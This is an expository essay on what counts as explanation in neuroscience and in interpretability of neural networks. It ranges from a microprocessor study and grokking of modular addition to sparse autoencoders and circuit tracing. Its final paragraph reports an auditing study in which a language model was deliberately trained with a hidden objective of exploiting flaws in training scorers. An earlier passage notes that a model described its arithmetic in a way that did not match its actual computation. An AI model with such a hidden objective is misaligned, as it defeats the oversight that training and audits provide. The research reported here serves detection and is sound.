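Philosophers disagree about what the explanation is in a case like this. For Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver, an explanation depends on an objective relation between the phenomenon and what produces it. On the strongest version of their view, the channels themselves explain the spike, and did so before anyone discovered them. Craver distrusts the feeling of having understood, because "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Others think an explanation is a representation that somebody can grasp, such as the diagrams Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe. If de Regt is right that understanding a theory depends partly on scientists' skills, later scientists may understand a theory that baffled earlier ones.

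Thompson is closer to Salmon and Craver. She argues that an explanation sent by aliens could be true even if nobody on Earth could follow it. But she also thinks scientists should look for explanations that some people will eventually be able to follow, because the others will have no influence on science.

Some of this dispute is about the word "explanation", which can mean either what produces a phenomenon or someone's account of it. The scientist's complete record of the student's brain activity, billions of numbers long, isn't an explanation in either sense. If an explanation has to be graspable, the record is too long to be one. If the explanation is the mechanism itself, the record at best describes part of it, and doesn't show which activity affected the student's answer. Salmon himself held that nobody can explain every aspect of an event, only the aspects someone has asked about.

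### Donkey Kong under the microscope

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods lead to the right explanation, because nobody knows what the right explanation is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. This chip ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor as each game started up, and the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

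They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. If the instruction is to add, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which takes numbers from small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains a row of one-bit adders, one for each column of the binary sum. Each adder is made of logic gates, which are each made of a few transistors.

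They began with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort some of the transistors into types by their connections. It separated those that store a value from those that mostly reverse a signal. The sorting was partly right, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't show how the chip computes anything.

Next, they damaged the chip by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games worked. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong, though a careless researcher could have concluded from these results that some were. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth column of a sum to the fifth. Jamming it may crash only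 the games that need this carry while they start up.

Neuroscientists often try to work out what a neuron does from what it responds to. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to particular brightnesses, much as some neurons in the visual system are. The researchers plotted five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The chip was probably just doing different things at brighter and darker stages of the game.

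Other results looked surprisingly like results from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, although the activity of the whole group was far from random. When the researchers averaged the activity over small regions, as a brain scan does, each region had its own rhythms. Many neuroscientists think such rhythms help parts of the brain communicate, but in the chip they were by-products of the computation.

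Jonas and Kording used a test called Granger causality to see which regions of the chip influenced which others. One signal passes the test as a cause of another if adding its past to the other's past improves predictions of the other's future. The test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

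Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six signals and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading from memory and writing to it. You could know about both the clock and the switching without knowing that the chip can add or that it follows stored instructions. They had complete information about the implementation, but none of their analyses led them to the algorithm.

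### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Methods that fail on the 6502 might work on a brain, because the two differ in several ways. Engineers designed the chip and gave its parts precise jobs. In a brain, many neurons may share a job, their signals are noisy, and healthy areas can sometimes take over from damaged ones. A typical neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences but think most of them should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can record or change any part of it. Their answer is more convincing for some methods than for others. Averaging the activity in a region makes sense if neighbouring neurons do similar work, as they do in some parts of the brain, but not if each does something different. The games are also rather unlike an animal's behaviours. Donkey Kong and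 Pitfall run on the same wiring and differ because of the program on the cartridge. A brain's skills depend largely on its connections, so it is more reasonable to look for them there.

Better experiments would also have helped, as Jonas and Kording agree. If the chip had repeated a single sum while they disabled its transistors, they would have learned much more about what each transistor does. It would have helped even more to suspect that the chip contained an adder, because a researcher could then feed in 27 and 15 and look for 42. But neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to do just one thing, because even a simple task involves perception, attention and movement. They also don't know in advance what a brain's equivalents of adders are. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that bigger recordings will be enough without better ideas about what the brain is computing, but it doesn't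 show that recordings are useless to someone who has such an idea.

### Better predictions, less understanding

Jonas and Kording could predict everything their chip would do by running the simulation, but this did not give them an understanding of how it worked. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that some neuroscientists now face a trade-off between prediction and understanding, because the models that best predict neural activity are the hardest to understand.

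One of her examples is the decoding of movements from the motor cortex, which allows a paralysed person to control a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers could do this with a simple model from 1986. In this model, each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in one particular direction. To predict a movement, you draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, make it longer the more the neuron fires, and add up the arrows. If the "down" neuron's arrow is 8 units long, the "left" neuron's is 2, and the "up" and "right" neurons have none, the total points about 14° to the left of straight down. You can see without calculating that more activity in the "left" neuron would turn the predicted movement further left.

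The model's assumptions are false. Neurons in the motor cortex don't follow such a simple rule, and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread. Artificial neural networks trained on brain recordings don't depend on these assumptions. In laboratory tests, they have controlled movements faster and more accurately than the best of the older methods, and they work better when neurons' responses change from day to day. But nobody can tell from looking at one of these networks how a little more activity in a given neuron would change the movement.

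Chirimuuta describes a similar change in research on vision. Early models of cells in the eye added up the light in one part of a cell's field of view and subtracted the light in another. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well, but failed with photographs. A network trained on 25 minutes of moving images and the cells' responses to them does much better. Even when trained only on random flicker, like the static on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

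Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models are easier to understand: researchers can draw them as simple wiring diagrams, their assumptions about what neurons do are explicit, their outputs are roughly proportional to their inputs, and anybody can write down the function they compute. A trained network has none of these advantages. She thinks the trade-off would remain even if researchers learned to extract the network's function, because the equation would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. She limits her claim to complex systems whose behaviour scientists want to predict outside simplified laboratory conditions.

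Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that complex models are harder to understand. They reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that understanding a model is only a means to this. In their example, Bob has a simple model with two factors and understands it perfectly. Alice has a more accurate model with five factors, but she forgets one and sometimes mixes up the numbers she should multiply the others by. Suppose the behaviour they want to predict is:

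y = 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e

and that c is 20 while the other factors are all 10, so that y is 34. Bob adds a and b and gets 20. Alice leaves out e and swaps the multipliers for c and d, and still gets 28. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob, although she understands her own model less well.

The example does show that a model's simplicity is a poor measure of how much it can teach us. But a neuroscientist with a trained network is usually in a worse position than Alice, who misremembers her equation but can still use it in her head. The neuroscientist usually has no equation she can use that way. The example also measures understanding mostly by accurate prediction, and Chirimuuta denies that we should. Crook and Kästner themselves require more, including being able to answer many questions about the phenomenon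 and describe ways of controlling it.

One of their real cases supports them better. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory briefly. Some of the networks had connections that changed temporarily with use, as synapses do, and some didn't. Both kinds could ignore distractions, but those with changeable connections coped better when the researchers removed some connections, and their activity was more like activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The researchers learned something about what temporary changes in synapses might be for without having to understand every unit. Chirimuuta seems right that the most accurate model is often the hardest to follow, but neuroscientists can still learn from such a model by experimenting on it.

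### What would each side count as an explanation?

These researchers disagree partly because they want different kinds of explanation. Thompson distinguishes several, and the chip's sum can illustrate them.

| Kind of explanation | What it has to provide | For the chip adding 27 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The physical parts, what they do and how they are organised | Which transistors make up each gate, and how the gates pass on a carry |
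| Interventionist | What would happen if something were different | Without the carry from the fourth column to the fifth, the answer would be 26 |
| Functional | The simpler abilities that combine to produce the ability | Adding numbers consists of adding columns and carrying |
| Minimal-model | Why physically different systems behave alike | Whatever a device is made of, it has to carry if it adds in columns |

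Jonas and Kording wanted a functional explanation of the chip and a mechanistic explanation of how the transistors carry out each function. Chirimuuta wants to know what the neurons compute and why they compute that rather than something else. She doesn't ask the motor-cortex models for a mechanism, since neither the old models nor the networks represent the brain's actual wiring. She allows that the networks may provide interventionist explanations, because they can predict how a cell would have responded to a different picture. Crook and Kästner are willing to combine partial explanations of any kind from many models.

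Thompson adds that we can explain a system by describing how it came to be. We would explain the chip by describing its designers' work, and a brain by describing its evolution and learning. She thinks neuroscientists who use artificial networks often want this kind of explanation, while their critics complain that they haven't provided a mechanistic one.

She also warns against confusing any of these with the statistician's use of "explain". The ratings of physics concepts explained 82% of the variation in the professors' brain activity, which means that predictions based on the ratings had 82% less total squared error than always guessing the average. The figure is useful, but it doesn't tell us why the professors' brains respond as they do.

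### Why brain talk is convincing

A description of brain activity can also seem to explain more than it does. In "The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations" (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting their own knowledge aside when they imagine someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some people read a version that also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits that brain scans had linked with self-knowledge, though this did not improve the reasoning.

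People rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. Among 81 adults with no training in neuroscience, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but barely changed the rating of good ones, from 0.86 to 0.90. Students on a neuroscience course made the same mistake, even at the end of the course. Experts didn't, and they rated the good explanations lower with the irrelevant neuroscience added.

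Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* objects that the experiments didn't show neuroscience to be special, because any scientific-sounding addition might have had the same effect. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor later found some support for this in other sciences. People preferred explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. The neuroscience in the original experiments had also made the explanations longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying.

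Pictures of brains seem to matter much less. A separate 2008 study reported that a brain image made a news article more believable. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and the true effect could plausibly have been zero.

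Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments on neuroscience text and brain images. Adding neuroscience had a mild effect, which varied a lot between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when the same people saw explanations with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when researchers asked people how satisfied they were or how well they thought they understood than when they asked for a jury's verdict or how convincing something was. Irrelevant neuroscience can probably make people a little more satisfied with an explanation, but it is less clear that it changes many minds.

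Researchers also have to be sure that the neuroscience they add is irrelevant. The psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett points out that one later study added descriptions of real brain research to articles about education, and that this research arguably supported the articles' claims. If it did, readers had good reason to prefer the articles that included it.

### A compass in a fly's brain

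Describing neural activity helps explain how a brain works when researchers know what the activity is for, how one pattern leads to the next, and what happens when they change it. They know all three for a fruit fly's sense of direction.

A fly can keep track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded activity in a ring-shaped part of the brain while flies walked on a floating ball. A single patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved round the ring like a compass needle as the fly turned. In the dark, the patch still followed the fly's turns, but less accurately.

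This alone would only have let researchers read the fly's direction from its brain. But they also found two other sets of neurons that connect with the ring, one shifted a step clockwise and the other a step anticlockwise. When the fly turns one way, one of these sets becomes more active and pushes the patch along, and when the fly turns the other way, the other set pushes the patch back. So the circuit tracks the fly's direction by adding up its turns.

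Researchers have also moved the patch themselves. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to activate a different part of the ring. The old patch disappeared, and the new one moved as the fly turned. Two years later, Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues shifted the patch in flies that were walking in a steady direction, and the flies turned, which brought it back.

This explanation answers all three of Marr's questions. It needs the pattern of activity, because the patch's position on the ring represents the fly's direction, but it can leave out each neuron's exact firing rate. It also lets us predict new cases. For example, if someone silenced the neurons that push the patch clockwise, the compass should go wrong when the fly makes the turns those neurons normally register.

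Mammals also keep track of where they are by combining distances and directions, as Richmond describes in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*. Some of their neurons, called place cells, respond when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers have debated whether these cells represent where the animal is or the direction it intends to go. It is much harder to say what a student's brain represents when she grasps why the Moon has phases. Nobody yet knows which pattern of neural activity to alter, or what she should get wrong as a result.

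## Can a network's activations explain what the network does?

Nobody can record every neuron in the student's brain, but anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read every number in it. They can give it the same input repeatedly, change a single weight or activation, and see exactly what difference that makes. People still call these networks black boxes because someone can look at all the numbers and not know how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

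Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. A student can understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, which nobody chose. If one of them is −0.27, we can calculate what it contributes to the next unit's total, but that doesn't tell us how the network recognises a cat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers in this position to a physicist who could measure and move every atom.

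### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a decoder for an artificial network's activations. Suppose a language model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict the next word. To predict "are" rather than "is", it has to keep track of whether the subject is plural. Researchers can record the activations at the word "cabinet" in many such sentences and train a probe to tell plural subjects from singular ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether the subject is plural.

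A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and trained probes to predict the labels from a network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer did well by memorising each word's label. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy later showed that networks carry information they don't need for their task, so a probe may find something that the network never uses.

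Probes only find what researchers think of looking for. To find other things, researchers try to extract features, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe as interpretable properties that a network encodes as directions in its activation space. It would be convenient if each unit encoded one feature, but many units respond to several unrelated things. For example, a layer with only two units could encode three features like this:

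- bridges: (1, 0)
- rhymes: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120° apart, so a later layer can distinguish the three features as long as only one is active at a time. But the first unit's activity changes with all three, so someone who studied only that unit would be confused.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English text, Japanese text or a photograph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that the method depends on the theory that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. The autoencoder will produce a list of directions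 even if the network represents something in another way.

Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to find out what information it uses. They can set some activations to zero, or replace them with activations recorded from another input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent something, such as the fact that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. First, a probe must be able to find that information in the activations. Second, the network must use the information, so that removing it makes the network worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the subject. If researchers copy the information from "The keys to the cabinet" into the activations for "The key to the cabinet", the network should wrongly continue with "are".

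Interventions can mislead researchers too. When Templeton and colleagues turned the bridge feature up to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature could affect what the model wrote, but the model would never have reached that state by itself. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that replacing activations can sometimes change the output through a normally inactive pathway, so researchers may get the result they expected from activations that ordinarily play no part in the task.

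### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used all of this on a network small enough to explain almost completely. Its task was modular addition, the kind of addition we do with clocks. Eight hours after 7 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30° of the clock face, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

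The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nobody had told the network about circles. But when Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations, they concluded that it was adding by rotation. Here are the steps, with the numbers for an ordinary clock:

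1. Turn each number into an angle, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine. This gives (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. This gives (0, 1), which is the direction of 90°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.
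4. Give the answer with the highest score.

With 113 hours on one clock face, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart. The network avoided this by using five clocks, with an hour turning the hand by a different amount on each. On one clock, an hour is about 44.6°, so the neighbours of the right answer score only 0.71. An answer eight hours too late still scores 0.998 there, because eight hours almost make a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on another clock. If all five clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

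### Taking the clocks away

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this explanation. The weights that encode the input numbers followed regular waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of these, one for each clock. The activity of 433 of the hidden layer's 512 units closely followed a formula involving just one clock. The formula for the final scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

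The researchers then tested these observations by replacing the activity of the 433 units with the values their formulas predicted. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account, rose by only 3%. The loss became much worse when they removed any one of the five clocks from the outputs, but it fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five clocks, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. When they removed the hidden layer's ten directions that carried the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. They found broadly similar results in networks with more layers, other clock sizes and other amounts of training data.

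The explanation also helped them understand the sudden improvement. They tracked how much the network relied on the five clocks during training. For about the first 1,400 rounds, it just memorised pairs. Over the next 8,000 rounds, it built the clocks, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly improved. Only when it then lost the memorised answers did it suddenly become good at new pairs. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the clocks needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the case to philosophers as one where interpretability shows how a network learns as well as how it computes. The case also shows that sudden success needn't be the fast activation of an old prototype, as Churchland described it, since the weights here had been changing slowly for a long time before the answers noticeably improved.

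### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a language model vary how much one word affects another. In others, the researchers held the attention constant, which made it harder for the network to multiply cosines and sines. Both kinds arranged the numbers in circles, but the networks with constant attention seemed to add differently.

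On a clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3 o'clock, as do 1 and 2, and 5 and 10. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre of the clock. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so a network can add by checking which line a midpoint is nearest to. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, so a network needs several circles that fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left their network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they left it three.

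If a network uses the pizza method, it should be more confident about numbers that are close together on its circles. The network with fixed attention showed this pattern, but the one with ordinary attention didn't. For each of the fixed-attention network's main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm.

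In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that both kinds of network use the pizza method. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and trained 703 of each kind themselves. They looked at all the units for one circle together, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied units one at a time. In both kinds of network, the activations for all the pairs formed a filled-in disc, as midpoints do, rather than a ring. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description of what the networks have in common. Each circle narrows down the answer, and together the circles leave only one, just as 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves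 a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

If this is right, Nanda and colleagues were probably wrong about the second step, in which the network combines the angles. Removing whole circles couldn't have shown which method the network uses, because both methods depend on the circles. The circles have held up well, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies. But modular addition is about as simple as a task can be, and after two years researchers still disagreed about one of the network's four steps.

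### From sums to sentences

Language models can also do arithmetic, although nobody trains them only for that. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three of them represent numbers along a helix, a spring shape that combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. They argued that the models add using a version of the clock method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who studied some similar models, thought instead that arithmetic depended on many small rules of thumb, carried out by units that, for example, respond when the answer falls in a certain range.

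Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimated the total roughly, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these were enough to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which did not match the process they had traced in its activations.

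In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the Texas features should have made little difference.

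These are good explanations of particular answers, but they account for only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They also apply the method to a stand-in for the model, built from features that people can interpret more easily. In a companion paper on a smaller model, the best stand-in predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. To trace a single answer, the researchers must correct for what the features miss by adding terms that nobody can interpret.

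Features don't always beat simpler methods either. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on features from sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, especially when the requests were unlike those in the training data. They decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a request is probably harmful, which an ordinary probe can do without explaining how the model processes the request.

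### Does the network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend what they call the explanatory view. They argue that when a network can handle cases it hasn't seen, it has learned some structure from its training data, and the steps by which it uses that structure are an implicit explanation of its outputs. Researchers have to extract that explanation and put it in a form people can understand. The explanation must do more than predict the right outputs. The clock algorithm would predict most of the pizza network's answers, but it would be an unfaithful description because its intermediate steps wouldn't match the network's activations at each layer.

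They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- The explanation is about the network itself, rather than a larger product that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search engine.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to useful fictions.
- It traces causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

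The five clocks meet these conditions well. The definition also excludes a lot, including causes outside the network. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer because its search engine found a bad page, an explanation of the network alone will leave out the reason.

The enterprise also depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters in such a network's behaviour, given plenty of time, written notes and other tools. But a network might use what they call alien concepts, which affect its outputs but which nobody could ever translate into human terms. If there are many of these, researchers could have every activation and still be unable to explain the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for optimism, and they call for other researchers to state the principle precisely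 and then prove or refute it.

The modular addition network is encouraging because anyone who knows some trigonometry can learn how it works, even though no person would naturally add with five clocks. But people invented both trigonometry and modular addition long before the network learned to use them. Researchers would have better evidence for optimism if they extracted a concept that nobody had and taught it to people.

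### The recipe or the result

Lillicrap and Kording are much less optimistic about explaining trained networks. They think people can understand a system only if it can be described compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have been writing books about Go for centuries, but nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for playing it perfectly. Recognising objects may be more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and many other things that don't follow from any general principle. A network that recognises balloons and thousands of other objects has to store such knowledge in its weights. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000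 numbers.

They recommend looking at three things that people can describe compactly: the network's architecture (how its units are arranged and connected), the objective (what training rewards), and the learning rule (how each error changes the weights). They recommend the same for brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

The modular addition network supports both sides. It has about 225,000 weights, which Nanda and colleagues compressed into a formula and five frequencies, so at least some trained networks have compact descriptions. But they needed the learning rule to explain why the network stopped relying on memorised answers. Without a penalty for large weights or something similar, their networks never generalised.

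Knowing how a network was trained doesn't answer every question about it. Two networks trained in the same way from different random weights can use different frequencies, so nobody can know which clocks to remove without looking inside. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to a question, we can't work out which activations to change just from knowing that it learned by predicting the next word.

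Lillicrap and Kording would accept a description of a trained network as an explanation if somebody could use it to write the network directly, without training it. A patient programmer could probably do this from the explanation of modular addition. None of the results on Claude come close. The balloon example suggests that this is because a complete explanation of a language model might have to include most of what the model has learned about the world.

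### Two explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on tasks such as XOR, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. There is more than one way to work this out:

| First input | Second input | At least one on | Not both on | Only first on | Only second on | XOR |
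|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | yes | no | no | no |
| off | on | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| on | off | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| on | on | yes | no | no | no | no |

One method is to answer "yes" when the third and fourth columns both contain "yes". Another is to answer "yes" when either the fifth or the sixth does. These are different algorithms because they have different steps.

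Their XOR network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every group of units. For each candidate algorithm, they looked for units whose activations matched its steps. They then swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two incompatible algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. The researchers also started from parts of the network and looked for algorithms that fit them. They found many parts that could compute XOR alone, and several consistent interpretations of each.

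With only four possible inputs, activations can easily match an algorithm by luck. An explanation of the modular addition network has to fit 12,769 pairs, which rules out far more algorithms. Still, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two teams that studied the same network on a harder task and produced explanations that passed their own tests but contradicted each other.

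Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might not need a single explanation. If two explanations both let an engineer predict and control a network, she can use whichever is more convenient. This is reasonable for the engineer, but someone who wants to know what the network does should still want to find out which explanation is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers can choose between explanations by the standards scientists use for other theories. Among other things, a good explanation should be simple, bring separate observations together, and be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity. But these standards may not always favor one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity and admit that different measures can rank explanations differently.

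### Would it work on a random network?

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A few voxels in the fish's brain seemed to respond because the analysis tested thousands of voxels without allowing for chance, as some studies did at the time.

Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their methods to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders on language models. They automatically scored how easy each feature was to interpret, and features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. A researcher who saw only the scores could have mistaken a random model's features for something the model had learned.

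The features of trained models may still be real. Text already has patterns, and a random network preserves some of them, so one of its features may respond neatly to a particular word. Heap and colleagues found that the features of trained models were more abstract, a difference the scores didn't capture. An intervention like the one with Texas and California is also a much stronger test than a score, because a random model hasn't learned any capitals. But the control is easy to run, and a method that gives equally good results on trained and random networks can't be measuring what the network learned.

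### Too many circuits to check

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some task. Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit because their networks were tiny. The hidden layer of the modular addition network has 512 units, which can form about 10¹⁵⁴ different groups, far too many to check.

A search through many possibilities can still be easy, since clever methods can skip most of them. But Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many questions about circuits, such as which is the smallest one that does a given job, are computationally hard. Unless computer scientists are wrong about how hard a whole family of problems is, no method can answer these questions quickly for every network. For many of them, even an approximate answer is hard to find.

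These proofs concern the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that researchers can answer quickly. Suppose we switch off all 512 units and then switch them back on in a fixed order. At some point the network starts doing its job, and we can find such a point with about nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. The units that are on at that point are enough for the job, but they would not be enough without the last one switched on. This circuit may still be much larger than necessary.

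Researchers can also train networks that are easier to explain. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in late 2025 that when they forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero, the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed equally well. One circuit, which closes a quotation with the right kind of mark, was simple enough to draw. However, such models need far more computation to train, and explaining them doesn't explain the models people already use.

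### Do explanations help people predict a network?

If an explanation of a network gives people understanding, they should be able to predict what the network will do in a new case. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 with single units of a network that recognises images. People saw pictures that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs and 82% after seeing images that researchers had generated to show what the unit responds to. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. But knowing what activates one unit is far from enough to predict what the whole network will do.

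Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) asked people to predict the outputs of networks that classified film reviews and data about people's incomes. They compared five methods of explanation, none of which traced a network's mechanism. Most made no clear difference to people's predictions. One that did help showed people a prototype, a typical example that the network treated in the same way, which seems to fit Churchland's emphasis on prototypes. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations had helped them, so people seem to have the same illusion of explanatory depth about networks that they have about zips.

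In a more realistic test, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit mistakes in the programs that score models during training. Four teams, unaware of this, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them could inspect its activations and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Some of the successful teams used features from a sparse autoencoder, but they also searched the training data, which contained many clues to the objective. Giving a fifth team the activations without the training data would have better tested what the activations can explain.

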